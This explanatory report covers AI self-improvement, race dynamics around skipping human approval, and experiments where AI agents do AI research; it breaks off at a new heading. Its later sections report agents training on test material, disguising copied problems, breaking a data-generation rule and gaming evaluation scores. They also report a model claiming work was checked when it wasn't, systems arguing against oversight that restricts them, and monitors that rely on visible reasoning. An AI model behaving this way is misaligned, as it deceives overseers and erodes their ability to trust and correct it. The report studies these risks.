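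In the usual model, capability equals software efficiency (A) times training compute (T). Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T. If T is stuck at 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 5,000 to 10,000 as A rises from 10 to 50 to 100. After that, it stays at 10,000 however good the algorithms become, because the company lacks the compute to use them.

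Reality is presumably somewhere in between. Companies may also have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected to have more compute, in which case researchers with a fixed supply would look for different ones. Forethought is generally optimistic about getting round bottlenecks, but it takes this one seriously. If software progress were half as fast with training compute held constant, r would halve, which could "very plausibly block" an explosion. Halving Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9, would put all of them below 1.

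The dispute over compute depends largely on how well results from small models carry over to large ones. Josephson also identifies this as a key crux in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post for Epoch AI. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and might learn to do it better. A company could test the effects of labour and compute directly by randomly varying how much of each its teams get. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

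### Tasks that AI can't do

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and ten of them go on work that only people can do. If AI does the rest a hundred times as fast, the other ninety days shrink to less than one, and the project takes about eleven days. If AI does the rest instantly, the project still takes ten. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which implies that if 10% of the work can't be sped up, the whole speeds up at most tenfold.

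Amdahl's law assumes that every task is indispensable. In practice, researchers can often do less of a slow task and more of a fast one, for instance by running ten rough experiments instead of carefully designing one. Tadepalli's model allows for some of this substitution and lets people concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do. If people are needed for 10% of tasks and no substitution is possible, total research capacity can grow at most tenfold. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli uses (an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks), the limit is about 370-fold. Progress would speed up by less than research capacity grows, because researchers duplicate one another's work, but substitution would still make a very large difference.

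The human share of the work can also shrink. When it falls from 10% to 1%, Amdahl's limit on the speedup rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. This is why Tadepalli's model allows an explosion even though people always do some of the work.

Sceptics can reply that the last few tasks may be the hardest to automate. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's argument points out that AI progress depends on search, computation, storage and many smaller components, any of which could hold back the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones says that how much AI accelerates a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good data on which AI research tasks will stay hard or how much they would slow progress. A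 human approval step differs from the other bottlenecks because a company could automate it, so it remains only if the company chooses to keep it.

### Parallel work and data

Doubling the inputs to research may not double its useful output, because two teams that write the same paper have produced only one useful paper. A factory owner, by contrast, can at least double output by doubling the workers, machines and land and building a second factory. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that a project can use only so many researchers at any given time, a limit that the standard growth equation leaves out.

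Trammell adds a quantity called "parallelization technology", which covers whatever lets a project divide work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as a system that coordinates a team of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the standard results hold. If it improves more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

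Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can share code and experiment logs and don't need years of training. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time gain when machines take over research. But copies of one model tend to approach problems in similar ways, and some computations have to wait for earlier ones. Nobody has measured how many agents can usefully work together. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when the extra agents mostly interfere with one another's work.

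Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even today's rate of progress. AI research can cope with a shortage better than most fields, because AI systems can learn from results that a computer can check quickly.

Besides a shortage of data, Forethought identifies two less obvious problems. The first is data quality. Companies now improve their data by drawing on human experts and on software that people have built, but AI that is better than any expert will have to produce its own examples. The second is a "paradigm tax". Current models understand today's methods partly because people have written millions of pages about them, and no such literature will exist for a method that an AI system has just invented.

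Forethought expects these problems to slow the chain without stopping it from accelerating. If successive steps would have taken twelve, ten and eight months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take eighteen, fifteen and twelve months, so each step is still shorter than the last. This requires the slowdown to stay roughly the same at every step. If good training data became steadily harder to produce as models improved, later steps could stop being shorter than earlier ones.

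### Time per generation

Real successor chains improve in steps, because a new training method doesn't help its inventors until someone has used it to train a model and put that model to work. The growth models in the previous section instead treat improvement as continuous, with each small gain immediately helping to produce the next. Ord shows that accounting for the steps changes which kinds of growth are possible.

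If capability, A, grows continuously at a rate of A² per year and starts at 1, it becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the improvement instead arrives only once a year, so that each system adds A² to the capability of the last, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date and is only 2 after one year.

The same is true of any chain with a fixed generation time. By any given date, the chain has completed a finite number of generations, and each has added a finite amount, so the total is finite however large the gains are. To reach infinity by a particular date, the chain must complete infinitely many generations before then, which requires the generation time to shrink toward zero.

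Ord's Singularity Theorem gives the exact conditions. Let Tₙ be the time that the nth trip takes, and ΔAₙ the amount by which it raises capability. Growth is singular if and only if both of these hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total (the Zeno condition).
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit (the boundlessness condition).

If the times per generation add up to infinity, only finitely many generations finish before any given date. If the gains in capability add up to a finite total, capability stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many generations. If the times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, the chain completes infinitely many generations by a finite date, and capability passes every level by then.

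Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. If the trips take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their times shrink toward zero but the total still grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if capability multiplies by a huge factor on each trip. If the nth trip instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, and even tiny, shrinking gains are enough for singular growth. At the hundredth trip the two schedules differ by less than 5%. No measurement of a real AI company could tell them apart, and no finite run of data could show whether the conditions hold, because they concern an endless sequence.

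The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described the best-known case in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI systems take over the work of producing the doublings. Once their computers are twice as fast, they need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, then a quarter. These times add up to 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4, so infinitely many doublings would take only four years.

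In this example, the tenth doubling takes about a day and a half, and the twentieth about two minutes. Somebody would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips within each of those periods. The example also ignores that past doublings have required more and more labour and capital.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An improvement loop can take decades to produce a successor to today's chip-making machines, months to find a better way of training models, or seconds to change the software around a model. But the very short loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably run out of gains if nothing else changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that benchmarks leave out bottlenecks such as the long wait to learn whether a new algorithm really improved a model.

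A floor on generation time therefore rules out singular growth. It doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. If each trip round the loop takes the same time and multiplies capability by the same factor, growth is exponential, and if the factor rises, growth is faster than exponential. Suppose a company can never get round its loop in less than three months, and each trip brings three doublings of software efficiency. A year then holds twelve doublings, which would take four and a half years at the recent pace of one every 4.5 months. If the trips bring one, two, four and eight doublings instead, the year holds fifteen, or more than five and a half years' worth. (The gains are invented, but nothing in the theorem forbids them.)

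Ord describes an explosion in several phases. At first people set the pace, and growth is exponential. As AI takes over, the time per generation falls towards what machines alone would need, and the growth rate climbs. Once that time can fall no further, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate, until capability approaches some limit and levels off. Growth is faster than exponential only in the middle phase, though a great deal could happen during it. Even without that phase, a chain that ran ten times as fast as human research would produce a decade of progress every year.

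Reaching infinity would also mean less than it seems to on some measures. If a system's error rate on one kind of task falls to zero at a certain date, the average time between its errors becomes infinite then, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at that kind of task. Ord gives the same warning about METR's time horizon.

### Ways round long training runs

The most obvious limit on how short a generation can be today is the training run, which can last three months or more. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow acceleration. In its simplest version, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If a company also has to retrain its model each time, the pace of the whole loop doubles only if training time also halves. The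 company can halve it by using one more doubling of efficiency to train faster rather than to build a better model. That makes six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

This version assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. If AI takes over research suddenly, while runs are still long, the delay is much longer. Forethought simulated this case with software already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows the time from full automation until capability becomes infinite in the model.

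| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 100 days | First run takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining roughly triples the time an explosion takes if the first training run lasts 100 days, and doubles it if the first run lasts 30. Forethought calls the note behind these estimates rough, and considers an explosion in under ten months unlikely unless runs shorten beforehand or companies find large gains that don't require retraining. But the estimates measure the time until progress becomes infinite, a point no real chain will reach, and several years' worth of progress could arrive well before then. The model also assumes a company can turn any gain in efficiency into a shorter run, which works only if the company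 can split training across enough chips. Forethought accepts that retraining could be a much bigger obstacle if it can't.

A company can avoid some of the wait by improving a model it already has, through further training or better tools and instructions. It can also reduce the compute each copy of the model needs, so that it can run more automated researchers at once. In a chain that relied on such improvements, each generation could take weeks or less.

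Forethought left these workarounds out of its calculations but allowed that they might make a very fast takeoff possible. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would hold progress back, and consider it unclear how far the workarounds can go. Some have low limits. For example, if a company's code already gets half of the theoretical maximum out of its chips, perfecting it can only double the speed. Repeated training of the same model has no such obvious limit, but nobody has shown that it can replace new models for several generations in a row. If it can, something else will become the slowest part of the loop, quite possibly the wait for a person's approval.

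## Models of competition and the cost of waiting for approval

If an approval step always takes the same time, it takes up a larger share of each generation as the rest of the work speeds up. In a hypothetical example, AI work takes six months in the first generation and that time halves with each later generation, while people always take one month to approve the result.

| Generation | AI work | Approval's share of the cycle | Speed of a rival without approval |
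|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 14% | 1.17 times as fast |
| 2 | 3 months | 25% | 1.33 times |
| 3 | 1.5 months | 40% | 1.67 times |
| 4 | 0.75 months | 57% | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 0.375 months | 73% | 3.7 times |

Each review still takes a month, but that month sets the company much further back as development speeds up. If both companies start together, the rival completes its fifth generation after 11.6 months, when the company that waits has completed two and is partway through its third. To hold the rival's advantage at 1.17, the reviewers would have to speed up as well, spending only about two days on the fifth generation.

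A company could avoid much of the delay by letting AI systems start on the next generation while people are still reviewing the current one, but then a model that nobody has approved would be building its successor.

The illustration shows what a company loses by waiting for approval, but not whether it would stop waiting. That depends on what the company would gain by being first, what it would lose in a disaster and how it expects its rivals to behave.

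### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of caution s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so caution lowers its score, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

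A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it finds losing as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that capability matters a lot and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own caution. The simplest case is one where teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its caution by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting another team win. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

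s = μ / (e × n)

or at full caution, if the formula gives more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less caution. No team gains from this in the end. If all of them took full precautions, each would have the same 1/n chance of winning, without the disasters. A company that drops its approval steps because it expects its rivals to do the same is in a similar position.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With μ set to 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

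| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. When teams know everybody's capability, the danger comes from close races. The leader then goes just fast enough that overtaking isn't worthwhile for the second team, so its caution equals its lead divided by enmity. With an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.1 has a caution of only 0.1. Extra teams usually add risk, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took chances.

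The finding that knowledge about rivals is dangerous depends partly on the assumption that the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a lead improves the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. Rivals who learn about each other may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions. With enough luck, the reduction in competition is the stronger effect, and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Public knowledge is more dangerous only when small leads are decisive, which might well be true of a successor chain if a small early lead compounds.

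### Rivals that can respond to each other

In both of these models, teams choose how cautious to be only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any moment. Under some conditions, the firms do not race.

Each firm can move at any speed from 0, a pause, to 1. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises, and shrinks at the lower rate β as its rival's rises. The result depends on the effective hazard, the constant level of risk that would make racing exactly as profitable as it is under the actual, changing risk:

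- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms race.
- Between that value and (1 − g) × α, they may either race or keep pace with the safety threshold.
- Above (1 − g) × α, racing flat out is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace is.

When α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case between them, with a hazard of 0.9. Both firms would earn more if they kept pace with each other, but neither can bring that about alone. If its rival never stops racing, a leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing on and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. The leader therefore keeps racing, though it gains only about 1.5% by doing so.

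In this range, secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build up a lead before its rival responds, so the firms will keep pace with each other only if that delay is short enough. At higher levels of risk, they keep pace however long the delay is. This matters for successor chains because the model that builds the next one may be in use inside a company well before outsiders know about it.

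Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about voluntary restraint. In the model, three companies each choose a fixed share of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. The takeoff lasts 18 months if they race, but would last 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. Gan assumed the 18 months, taking it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and fitted the strength of the competition to match it. The common rule would cut capability research to 0.06% of compute, which is close to a pause, and it does not account for what customers would lose.

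The model is more informative about why companies would race that fast. Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, a running total of risk, before it is worth accepting. For the three companies acting together, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A racing company needs 8.3 points, made up as follows:

- 0.25 points because it prefers profits sooner.
- 0.5 points because it counts only its own third of the danger that its speed creates.
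- 7.5 points because delay lowers its chance of winning the commercial prize.

On these figures, companies are reluctant to wait mostly because they fear falling behind. The split between causes looks more even when Gan removes them one at a time. Ending the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but only 39% if companies already count the full danger of their own research.

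The five one-month approvals in the illustration would put a company five months behind two rivals that skipped them. Gan's figures suggest this would reduce its chance of the prize from 33% to roughly 26%, a serious loss but far from certain defeat. The loss would be larger if customers cared about how many generations behind the company was, rather than how many months.

Adding competitors makes matters worse here too, cutting the time from 27.7 months with two companies to 14.6 with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, each one races even though it expects to lose on balance from reaching artificial general intelligence.

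### Selection among companies and systems

Race models assume that companies work out what is in their interest. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that companies could stop waiting for approval even if none of them makes that calculation. Natural selection needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that do well.

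In Hendrycks's account, selection works on companies as well as on AI systems. A company checks a system's output carefully at first, then drops the checks to save time after months or years without a correction. Companies that keep the checks lose out to those that don't, so the practice spreads. The systems that spread fastest are the ones that seem most useful to their owners, whether or not they are. Systems that are hard to switch off or good at gaining influence also tend to last longer. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential systems will probably be selfish, meaning that they act to spread themselves at people's expense, whether or not they intend to.

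Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that this argument is purely verbal, even though biology and economics have plenty of formal models of the subject. A formal model would have to specify how fast selection works, and the argument about approval steps is weak on this point. In the illustration, the company without approval completes five generations in less than a year. Few careful companies would go bankrupt in that time, so skipping approval would have to spread mainly by imitation. Imitation is much faster, but it depends on managers, who can decide not to copy the practice.

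Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, make a related objection about AI systems. So far, people decide which systems to develop, release and copy, much as breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. Selection therefore needn't produce selfish systems as long as people control which ones survive. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without supervision would be very dangerous.

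The breeding comparison is less reassuring about approval. Breeders get the traits they select for, and some have bred dogs to fight. Developers who mainly reward speed may get systems that favour fewer checks, even if the developers fully control which systems they copy. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) shows that they and Boudry agree that uncontrolled evolution is dangerous but disagree about how close it is. A bias against approval could develop even in the breeder scenario, whoever is right about the timing.

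### Why an AI system might advise against approval

Suppose a company asks an AI system how to shorten its development cycle, and the system recommends dropping the approval step. This could be sound advice, since approval takes up 73% of the cycle by the fifth generation in the illustration. A competent human consultant asked only about speed would also point to approval. The problem is that the company didn't include safety in its question.

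Selection could also lead AI systems to recommend less review. Suppose a developer repeatedly keeps the systems whose advice led to faster results and bases new ones on them. After several rounds, the remaining systems may recommend less review even to clients who would want more. This could happen without anyone intending it and without the systems having any preference about oversight.

Or the system could have a goal of its own that people might interfere with, and fewer approvals would leave it freer to pursue that goal. Hendrycks describes power-seeking agents that manipulate their overseers into delegating more decisions to them.

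The system could make the same recommendation in all three cases, but its behaviour in other situations would differ. The easiest way to test this is to change the request, so that the client explains the consequences of a failure and asks for the best schedule overall. A system that was giving sound advice should then recommend approval whenever it is worth the wait. If the system still recommends skipping a worthwhile approval step, it may have acquired a bias through selection or have a stake in the outcome.

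If selection is causing the bias, the bias should grow over generations, and grow faster where developers chose systems for speed than in comparable lines where they chose for something else. Boudry and Friederich say that any genuinely Darwinian explanation requires a gradual build-up over many generations. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for measurable thresholds that would show when a group of AI systems has become able to evolve.

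A tester could look for a system's own aims by asking it about two approval steps that cause the same delay and prevent the same amount of harm, only one of which restricts the system itself. Sound advice would treat both steps alike. It would be suspicious if the system argued harder against the step that restricts it, left out risks that it mentioned for the other step, or changed its advice when it believed nobody was watching.

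These signs are the hardest to rely on, because a system that recognised the test could hide its aims. Boudry and Friederich accept this, but point out that a system must already have selfish aims to hide them, so deception can't explain their origin. The explanations can also overlap, since selection for speed might produce a system with aims of its own.

These cases are still worth telling apart because their remedies differ. A company can correct one-sided advice by asking a better question, and it can correct a selected bias by changing what it rewards. If a system has its own aims, the company shouldn't rely on it at all for advice about oversight. Researchers have begun to test how current models behave under competition. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), for example, AI models play a race in which a safe move earns 1 unit of progress and an unsafe move earns 1.5.

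### Reasons to keep the step

A company that is ahead can use its lead to be cautious. In the illustration, a company that started five months before its rival could approve all five generations and still finish the fifth at the same time. After that it has no lead left, and each further approval would delay it by another month. For this to work, the leader also has to know roughly how far ahead it is, and its rival has to be unwilling to gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of technology races between states, finds that if the rivalry is moderate or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, but a capable state that is behind in a bitter rivalry is more likely to cut corners.

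Failures also harm the company that causes them, and Fudenberg and Koh show that a large enough shared risk can end a race without any outside rule. However, their model assumes that firms agree on how large the risk is. A company that thinks the danger is small may race even if it is large. Competition can also make companies too slow. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms sometimes delay deployment to learn from their rivals' trials.

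Review may save more time than it takes, by catching errors that would be slow to fix later. In the first generation of the illustration, repeating the AI work takes six months, so a one-month review that catches every serious error saves time on average if the chance of an error that would force the company to start again is more than 17%. By the fifth generation, repeating the work takes only 11 days, so a one-month review would take longer than redoing the work, even if an error were certain. But if successors inherited an unnoticed flaw in the first model, and the company had to redo all five generations, it would repeat 11.6 months of AI work. A one-month review at the start would then save time on average if the chance of such a flaw were more than about 9%. Saving time is therefore a reason to check for flaws that carry over from one model to the next, but not to review everything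 at the old pace. Preventing harm to people outside the company is a separate reason for review, which these calculations don't include.

Rivals can also agree to wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep pace with each other if the risk is in the middle range, because each knows that breaking away would make the other race. *The IAEA Solution* describes another self-enforcing pact, in which the side that is behind gives up one risky kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Gan, however, finds that a voluntary pledge to slow down wouldn't hold, since each company would gain by speeding up again. But the companies in Gan's model set their research shares only once, so they can't threaten to respond if a rival breaks the pledge.

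Under any agreement or law, whether real companies could make that threat depends on how quickly they would notice a broken promise. At the pace of the fifth generation, a company that secretly stopped waiting for approval would gain more than two and a half generations in a month. Monthly reports might be frequent enough for the earliest generations, but they would come too late by the fifth.

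## Experiments on how well AI does AI research

Most of the models of growth and competition assume that AI systems can already do AI research. Experiments can test how close today's systems are to doing so, one stage of the loop at a time. In nearly all of these experiments, people choose a problem and a way to score solutions, and an AI system tries to raise the score. The experiments therefore show much more about how well AI systems handle the later stages than about how well they choose problems.

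### Making code run faster

With every model release, Anthropic tests how much the new model can speed up code that trains a small AI model. The new model can repeatedly rewrite, run and time the code, but the result must pass the same correctness checks as the original. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Data Science Dojo reports a speedup of about 70 times for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, on what appears to be the same test.

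The multiples make the differences in time saved look larger than they are. If the original code takes an hour, a fourfold speed-up cuts that to 15 minutes, a 52-fold one to 69 seconds and a 70-fold one to 51 seconds. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code has, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training. A frontier company's own training code presumably has less room for improvement, because engineers have spent years on it. A person with a week might also get well beyond the fourfold speed-up recorded for humans. The comparison between models is more reliable, because they all worked on the same task.

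Tests of how well AI does AI research quickly become too easy for new models. An early one was RE-Bench, a 2024 set of open-ended machine-learning tasks with scores from human experts. By September 2026, when Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, recent models had passed the best human scores on many of the company's automated research tests, and it no longer ran them. METR, an outside evaluator, tested Mythos 5.1 on a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than two other recent Claude models. METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models for tasks like this one. If so, the result is weaker evidence of how the model would do on unfamiliar problems, although a company that wanted faster training code could train its models specifically to write it.

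### Training another model

A larger piece of the loop is post-training, the stage at which a company turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small raw model, a target benchmark in an area such as mathematics, coding or health advice, and ten hours on one high-end chip, but no training data or starter code. Each agent faced 28 combinations of four raw models and seven benchmarks. It compared their results with those of the versions that the models' makers had post-trained and released.

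| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Raw model | 7.5% |
| After training by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 9.9% |
| After training by Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 17.1% |
| Raw model shown a few worked examples | 18.1% |
| After training by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Makers' own versions | 51.1% |

The score more than doubled in about six months, but raw models can also improve without any training. They often fail because they give their answers in the wrong format, and a few worked examples in the prompt fix much of that. Measured from the 18.1% that raw models score with such examples, the best agent covered only about 15% of the distance to the makers' versions. These scores date from March 2026, and Opus 4.6 is now several releases behind the frontier.

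In a few cases, an agent trained a model to a higher score than the version released by the model's maker. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, against 67% for Google's own version. Google used far more computing time, but it was building a general assistant, while the agent only had to do well on one test. The same agent often trained on that test's own questions by mistake. When the researchers' automated judge caught this, they gave the run the model's score from before training, so the 89% should be from a clean run if the judge missed nothing. Epoch AI treats the average over all 28 combinations as a measure of broad competence at post-training. The average is broader than any single result, but the agents still trained a separate model for each benchmark, and a company needs one model that is good at everything.

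Some of the rule-breaking looked less like a mistake. Opus 4.6, the best performer, was flagged 12 times in 84 runs for using test material, and once renamed functions in a way that disguised copied problems. Another agent noted early on that the rules forbade it to generate training data with an OpenAI account, but generated some hours later after several failed attempts. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in its working memory by then. They also suggest that more capable agents find more ways to cheat, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.6%, a close second, and had no flags. If AI systems were designing their successors, a model trained on the test would look better than it was, and a company might choose it to build the next model.

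Later projects have raised scores on PostTrainBench by organising the agent's work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes one that keeps a tree of different attempts to assemble training data and records what worked. RSI-Dojo itself generates large numbers of post-training tasks, so that developers can train a model on records of agents attempting them. Each generation of models could then learn how to train models during its own training.

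### Designing the experiments

PostTrainBench mostly rewards known methods. Every agent relied mainly on the standard technique of training the model on example answers, and put its effort into the data and settings. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to work out how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, a problem with no standard solution. It stands in for people supervising AI more capable than they are.

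In the main version, a weak model judges which of two chat replies is better, and it is often wrong. The strong model has to learn from these judgements without ever seeing the correct answers. The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

(accuracy reached − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct answers − weak model's accuracy)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct answers. A method that gets it to 75% then recovers three-quarters of the gap. (The accuracies are invented.)

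Two of the researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared findings on a forum.

The comparison favours the agents somewhat. The two researchers tuned four published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit solutions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. People had also given each agent a different broad direction to start from. When Wen and colleagues left out these directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches and ended with a lower score.

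More detailed guidance did not help, and a fixed sequence of steps made the agents perform worse because it pushed them into full experiments before they had tested the underlying idea on a small scale. This seems to conflict with the later PostTrainBench results, where added structure helped, perhaps because a routine suits problems with well-known methods but hinders work on problems where the right method is unknown.

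A gain on small models helps a successor chain only if it carries over to large ones. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data that they had not used to develop it. Another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. This method had recovered 78% of the gap in the original setting, but here it gained half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they set the test up poorly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

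A follow-up by Anthropic was more successful with a large model. Agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattering the user, and closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. In one test, Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet had most of its safety training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempted solutions, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8. A weaker system had done a real part of the work of building a stronger one, although people had chosen the ten problems and the benchmarks. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

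The follow-up also compared the agents with six experienced safety researchers. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, and the researchers closed 20%. The agents made more than 150 attempts in one run, while the researchers had up to eight hours to devise a method and could not test and revise it, so Anthropic does not treat this as a direct contest.

The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners, covers more of the research process by coming up with ideas, running experiments and writing up the results. Its developers described it in *Nature* in March 2026. Chan and colleagues report that reviewers accepted one of its papers for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. The developers had selected three of its papers to submit, and the other two were not accepted. Workshops also have a lower bar than the main conferences.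 The reviewers judged whether the paper was worth presenting, which is far from showing that its idea would improve a frontier model.

### Knowing whether a result is real

When an agent is trying to raise a score, someone has to check that the score still measures what it was meant to. In the weak-to-strong project, some agents worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether their score rose. On the coding problems, agents wrote tests and ran the code, which gave them the right labels without a weak supervisor. Wen and colleagues had tried hard to remove such shortcuts but had not predicted these. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. They conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game.

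Cheating was less common in the follow-up. A monitoring model found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 records of agents' work, or 2.4%. The monitoring depends on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, which Anthropic warns future models may not do.

Agents also misreport ordinary work. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5. In 41 of them the model stated a guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In one case, it reported that a new software release looked healthy because it had searched for only one kind of error, while 77,000 errors of another kind piled up. If guesses stated as fact occurred at random at the same rate, a project of 20 uses would have about a 60% chance of containing at least one. The later Mythos 5.1 had milder weaknesses of the same kinds.

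Judging results also includes finding out why something went wrong. Anthropic tests this by giving a model the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on a past date and asking it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic believes a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scores lower. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks at OpenAI that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

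### Choosing the next step

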